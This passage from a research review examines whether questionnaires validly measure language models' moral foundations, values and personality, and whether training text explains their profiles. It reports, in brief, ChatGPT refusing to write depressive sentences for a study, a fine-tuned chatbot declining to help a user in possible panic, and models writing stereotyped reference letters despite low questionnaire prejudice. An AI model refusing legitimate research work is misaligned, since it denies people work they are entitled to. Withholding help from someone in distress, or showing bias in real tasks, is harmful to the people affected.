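Some dilemmas are also doubtful measures of the foundation they are meant to test. In one, a normally gentle dog has seriously injured a child, and a model scores a point for care if it advises the owner to put the dog down. Yet one of the MFQ's care items is the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. A model that cared about animals could agree with that statement, advise against putting the dog down, and be scored as inconsistent.

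The results for sexism and racism are more worrying, because the questionnaires were often misleading. The behavioural tasks were writing reference letters for men and women and recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black people who were moving house. Questionnaire scores correlated negatively with behaviour, from weakly to strongly, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to show more prejudice in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire but wrote the most stereotyped letters of any model. Reference letters are also the task closest to the hiring example in the 2024 study. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't.

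The questionnaire results did agree with one another. Models with higher authority scores tended to score higher on the protective, "benevolent" kind of sexism (a correlation of 0.43), and models with higher fairness scores tended to score lower on the hostile kind (−0.37). People show both patterns. With 17 models, correlations this small could be due to chance, and agreement between two questionnaires is little evidence of how a model behaves.

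### How far this applies to the 2024 method

The worst reliability problem can't arise in the same form in the 2024 study, because its models judged one response label at a time, with no order or numbering to affect the results. Rewording and punctuation could still have affected them. Pellert and colleagues used the standard wording of each item, and the main text reports no test with other phrasings, so we don't know how much the moral profiles would change if the items were reworded.

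The findings on behaviour apply less directly to the six models of 2024. Those models had no safety training of the kind that might make a chat model answer a questionnaire more politely than it acts, and they are not built to give advice or write reference letters. A fair test would use them for the sorting tasks the group had in mind, such as screening applications or flagging toxic posts, and check whether the results correlate with the questionnaire scores. It would need more than six models, because with six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

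## Whether the profiles are traces of training text and design

Pellert and colleagues looked for the cause of their models' profiles, including the lean toward authority, loyalty and purity, in the text that the models had learned from. Their argument goes like this:

1. People reveal their values, beliefs and biases when they write, so a large collection of text contains "sediments" of its many authors.
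2. A model that learns to predict words in this text picks up the sediments too, although nobody intends it to.
3. The model's architecture, the developers' choice and cleaning of the text, and any later fine-tuning on labelled examples all shape what it picks up.
4. Questionnaires consist of language, as the training text does, so a model's answers can make visible what it has learned.

The group compares models to people, whose nervous system constrains how their traits develop and whose education steers that development. But it uses "traits" as a metaphor for models, and it warns readers not to take the comparison too far or treat models as persons. A model's traits depend only on language, without the body and physical surroundings that also shape a person's. The group also concedes that researchers poorly understand how models acquire traits from text, and that several of its own assumptions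 are untested.

The assumption that a collection of text resembles the people who wrote it needs testing, because people also write about values they don't hold. Novels often portray vain and greedy characters, and much political writing describes what opponents believe. A model could learn such text perfectly and still end up with a profile that few of the writers share.

### Why the 2024 scores can't identify the cause

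The six English-language models differ in architecture, training text and fine-tuning, so a difference between two profiles could come from any of these. Comparing closely related models doesn't settle which. Multilingual DeBERTa, whose ten value scores were nearly level, learned from text in many languages, while DeBERTa, which scored high on achievement, learned mainly from English. The training text seems to explain this difference, but the two models may also have been fine-tuned differently. DistilBART presumably got most of what it learned from the same text as BART, yet its value scores varied more, which suggests that the difference between these two comes from design.

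Comparing a model with itself avoids some of these problems, because the architecture and training stay the same. Pellert and colleagues gave multilingual DeBERTa the Big Five Inventory in English and German, and it scored higher on agreeableness, openness and extraversion in English. They note that gaps like this could come from differences between the English and German training texts or from the translation of the items.

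The explanation is also flexible enough to fit almost any result. One can attribute similar profiles, like those on the English personality questionnaire, to what the models' training texts have in common, and different profiles, like those for values, to differences in text or design. Testing the explanation properly would mean predicting a profile in advance, for example by having people rate samples of the training text for the values they express. The group reports no analysis of the training text.

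The group proposes a better comparison, using a series of models that have exactly the same architecture and training settings and differ only in their training text. Such series exist because some developers regularly retrain a model on newer text, and the group cites one trained on Twitter posts. It also suggests checking whether text from particular communities on Reddit or 4chan gives models particular characteristics, and whether models trained on the books or film plots that a certain personality type prefers develop similar traits. Finally, the group asks whether the accidental filtering of text from and about sexual minorities has contributed to the models' low affirmation of gender diversity.

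These comparisons would need a baseline for chance variation. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two models trained on identical text can still differ somewhat. A change in the text matters only if it shifts the scores more than repeating the same training does.

### What a later study found about values in language

In a 2025 follow-up, Pellert, Lechner, Strohmaier and Indira Sen tested the narrower claim that models learn from text how values relate to one another. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in March 2026.

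The researchers analysed embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents the meaning of a piece of text, rather than models' answers to a questionnaire. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For each model, the researchers computed an embedding for each of the 57 portraits in the PVQ-RR, averaging the "he" and "she" versions. They then analysed the numbers as if they were survey data, with each position in the list taking the place of a respondent.

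Schwartz's circle requires opposing values to correlate negatively, but their raw embeddings hardly ever do, because all questionnaire items are similar pieces of language and what they share hides much of the difference in meaning. Hommel and Arslan reported the same problem in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, and retrained their model on sentence pairs in which a contradiction counted as a negative relation.

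The follow-up's method, called SQuID (Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials), needs no retraining. It averages the embeddings of all 57 portraits and subtracts this average from each one. The invented example below uses three portraits, each with an embedding of four numbers.

| Portrait of someone who values | Raw embedding | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Forming their own views | 9, 2, 6, 3 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
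| Making their own plans | 9, 3, 5, 3 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Obeying rules | 6, 1, 7, 6 | −2, −1, 1, 2 |
| Average | 8, 2, 6, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Before subtraction, "own views" and "obeying rules" correlate at 0.62, because both lists start high, drop, and rise again. After subtraction, they correlate at −0.89. The correlation between "own views" and "own plans" stays positive but falls from 0.97 to 0.71.

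This is the same arithmetic as centring a respondent's questionnaire scores. It also guarantees some negative correlations, because the numbers in each position must now add up to zero. With 19 unrelated values, the average correlation would be about −0.06. Evidence that a model has learned something about values must therefore come from whether the right pairs are negatively correlated, and how strongly, rather than from negative correlations appearing at all.

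The researchers averaged the three adjusted embeddings for each of the 19 values, then correlated every pair of values, 171 in all. They compared these correlations with the corresponding ones in human data. The two sets correlated at 0.74, so the embeddings accounted for 55% of the variation in the human correlations (0.74 squared is 0.55).

The three portraits for each value were also consistent with one another. Average internal consistency, a measure that approaches 1 when items meant to measure the same thing agree closely, was 0.77 for the embeddings and 0.70 for people. The embeddings were more consistent for 15 of the 19 values. This doesn't mean that the model grasps values better than people do, because people's answers also reflect moods, carelessness and real differences between, say, one kind of achievement and another, while an embedding depends only on the wording. Humility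 had the lowest consistency for both, at 0.46 for the embeddings and 0.47 for people.

Finally, the researchers drew a map on which values that correlate strongly lie close together, and rotated it to match a map based on answers from 49 countries. The rotated map recognisably showed Schwartz's circle, with universalism roughly opposite power and self-direction roughly opposite conformity. Agreement between the two maps was 0.88 along one axis and 0.82 along the other. Researchers usually call agreement from 0.85 to 0.94 fair, so the second axis fell slightly short. The clearest mismatch was stimulation, which lay much closer to hedonism than it does in people.

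All these results come from Linq-Embed-Mistral, the best of five models. The researchers had included it because it led the open models on a standard test of text similarity, so its success isn't simply the result of picking the winner afterwards. Google's Gemini embedding model reached 0.72 and 0.78 on the two axes, and each of the remaining three models scored below 0.6 on at least one axis. The weakest was a small model that other researchers had tuned on personality items. Some models evidently learn the circle much better than others. The published paper by Pellert and colleagues also applies the subtraction to three personality inventories, where it consistently widened the range of correlations.

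### Whether the model had memorised the questionnaire

The PVQ-RR and many descriptions of Schwartz's theory are freely available online. A model trained on them could place the portraits correctly without having learned anything about values from ordinary writing. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but don't consider it crucial. They didn't tell the models the aim of the study, and gave them either the questionnaire's standard instructions or no prompt. They add that their best model is of moderate size and does well on many other tasks, which suggests general ability.

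This reply is not fully convincing. Memorised text could affect an embedding even if the model has no information about the researchers' aim. The standard instructions are also part of the questionnaire, so they could make it easier to recognise.

Chat models seem familiar with an older, 40-item version. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. When the researchers hid the most informative word of a portrait, the models supplied it 57% of the time on average, compared with 31 to 35% for three other questionnaires, including the MFQ. The models also scored 0.91 out of 1 at matching portraits to the right values, while guessing would score about 0.1.

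Models could do both tasks without memorisation, though, because the portraits are fairly predictable and make it obvious what they measure. Asking for a portrait by its number alone was a better test of recall. The models' attempts had an average similarity of 0.37 to the originals, slightly less than the 0.41 that Han and colleagues got by using a general definition of the value instead. Most of the models probably had a good idea of the questionnaire's content without having memorised it. GPT-5 came much closer to recalling items across the four questionnaires, and larger models generally showed more familiarity than smaller ones from the same developer.

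None of this tested Linq-Embed-Mistral or the PVQ-RR, so memorisation remains possible in that case. But the result can be explained without it, since anyone who knows English can tell that obeying rules and going one's own way tend to conflict. The straightforward check would be to repeat the analysis on the same 19 values with newly written portraits, which no model can have seen.

Even if memorisation played no part, the follow-up study is about how values relate in language, not which values a model ranks highest. An embedding contains no rating of a portrait as "like me" or "not like me", and the correlations don't rank values by importance. A monk and a professional gambler could agree that thrill-seeking conflicts with obedience despite having very different priorities. Two models could similarly have the same circle and opposite value profiles. The study therefore supports the idea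 that models learn a good deal about values from text, but it gives no reason to think that a model scores low on tradition because the people who wrote its training text cared little for tradition.

### Whether new training text changes the scores

A more direct test of the explanation is to train a model on chosen text and see whether its scores change. Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models*, using the same general method as the 2024 study, with entailment scores as answers. They measured anxiety, depression and sense of coherence (the feeling that life is understandable, manageable and meaningful), but not values or moral foundations.

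Reuben and colleagues also improved the questions by rewriting each item as a pair of sentences about the same person, which avoids the mismatch between "her" and "me" in the 2024 study. In one pair, the model judges whether "It always happened to me" follows from "People whom I counted on disappointed me". It doesn't strictly follow, but the researchers kept the pairs ambiguous on purpose so that a "pessimistic" model would give a higher score than an "optimistic" one. They also varied the key words, for instance using "failed" as well as "disappointed", and adjusted the scores so that words wouldn't have an advantage just for being common.

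Across 88 models, most about the size of the smaller models of 2024, the scores were related as they are in people. Anxiety and depression correlated at 0.77, and both had strong negative correlations with sense of coherence.

For the experiment, the researchers took seven models and trained them further on one of three kinds of text:

- 200 sentences in a depressive mood, written by the language model Llama 2 because ChatGPT refused to write them
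- 280 sentences expressing a strong sense of coherence, written by ChatGPT
- 1,003 negative sentences from a collection of hate speech and offensive language, as a check on whether any unpleasant text would have the same effect

The models went through the sentences 20 times. The table shows how their average scores changed. The scale reflects the spread of scores among the 88 models, so a change of 1 is presumably about one standard deviation.

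| Training text | Anxiety | Depression | Sense of coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive mood | +0.31 | +0.67 | −0.81 |
| Strong sense of coherence | −0.33 | −0.26 | +0.25 |
| Hate speech | +0.06 | +0.37 | −0.65 |

All six changes in the first two rows were statistically significant and in the expected direction. This is good evidence that training text can change a model's questionnaire scores, and the depressive sentences had a substantial effect.

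The evidence that the text's content matters, beyond its negative tone, is weaker. None of the changes after hate speech was significant, but with only seven models, a fairly large effect can miss the threshold. Hate speech lowered sense of coherence (p = 0.06) almost as much as the depressive sentences did and raised depression by more than half as much, but it hardly changed anxiety. Average starting scores also differ between the three conditions, from 0.30 to 0.81 for sense of coherence, which makes them harder to compare.

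Such training may also affect what a model writes. In a preprint with the same title, Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) describe telling a small chatbot that the user might be having a panic attack. Before training on the depressive sentences, the chatbot offered to try to help. Afterward, it consistently replied that it wished it could help but couldn't. The researchers call this anecdotal, and the example doesn't appear in the published paper.

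The experiment shows that a small amount of one-sided text, repeated many times, can change a profile. Ordinary training text is vast and mixed, and its writers disagree widely, so it remains unclear whether such text leaves a profile that reflects their values. Testing this would require a version of the experiment for values that uses more realistic text. Researchers could, for example, train one copy of a model on religious sermons and another on travel blogs, then check whether the copies' scores for tradition and stimulation diverge.

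Reuben and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on sentence pairs for natural language inference consistently lowered the models' anxiety and depression scores, even though the pairs were not specifically about mental health. The 2024 models had the same kind of tuning, so part of their value and moral profiles may come from it rather than from the much larger body of text they learned from earlier.
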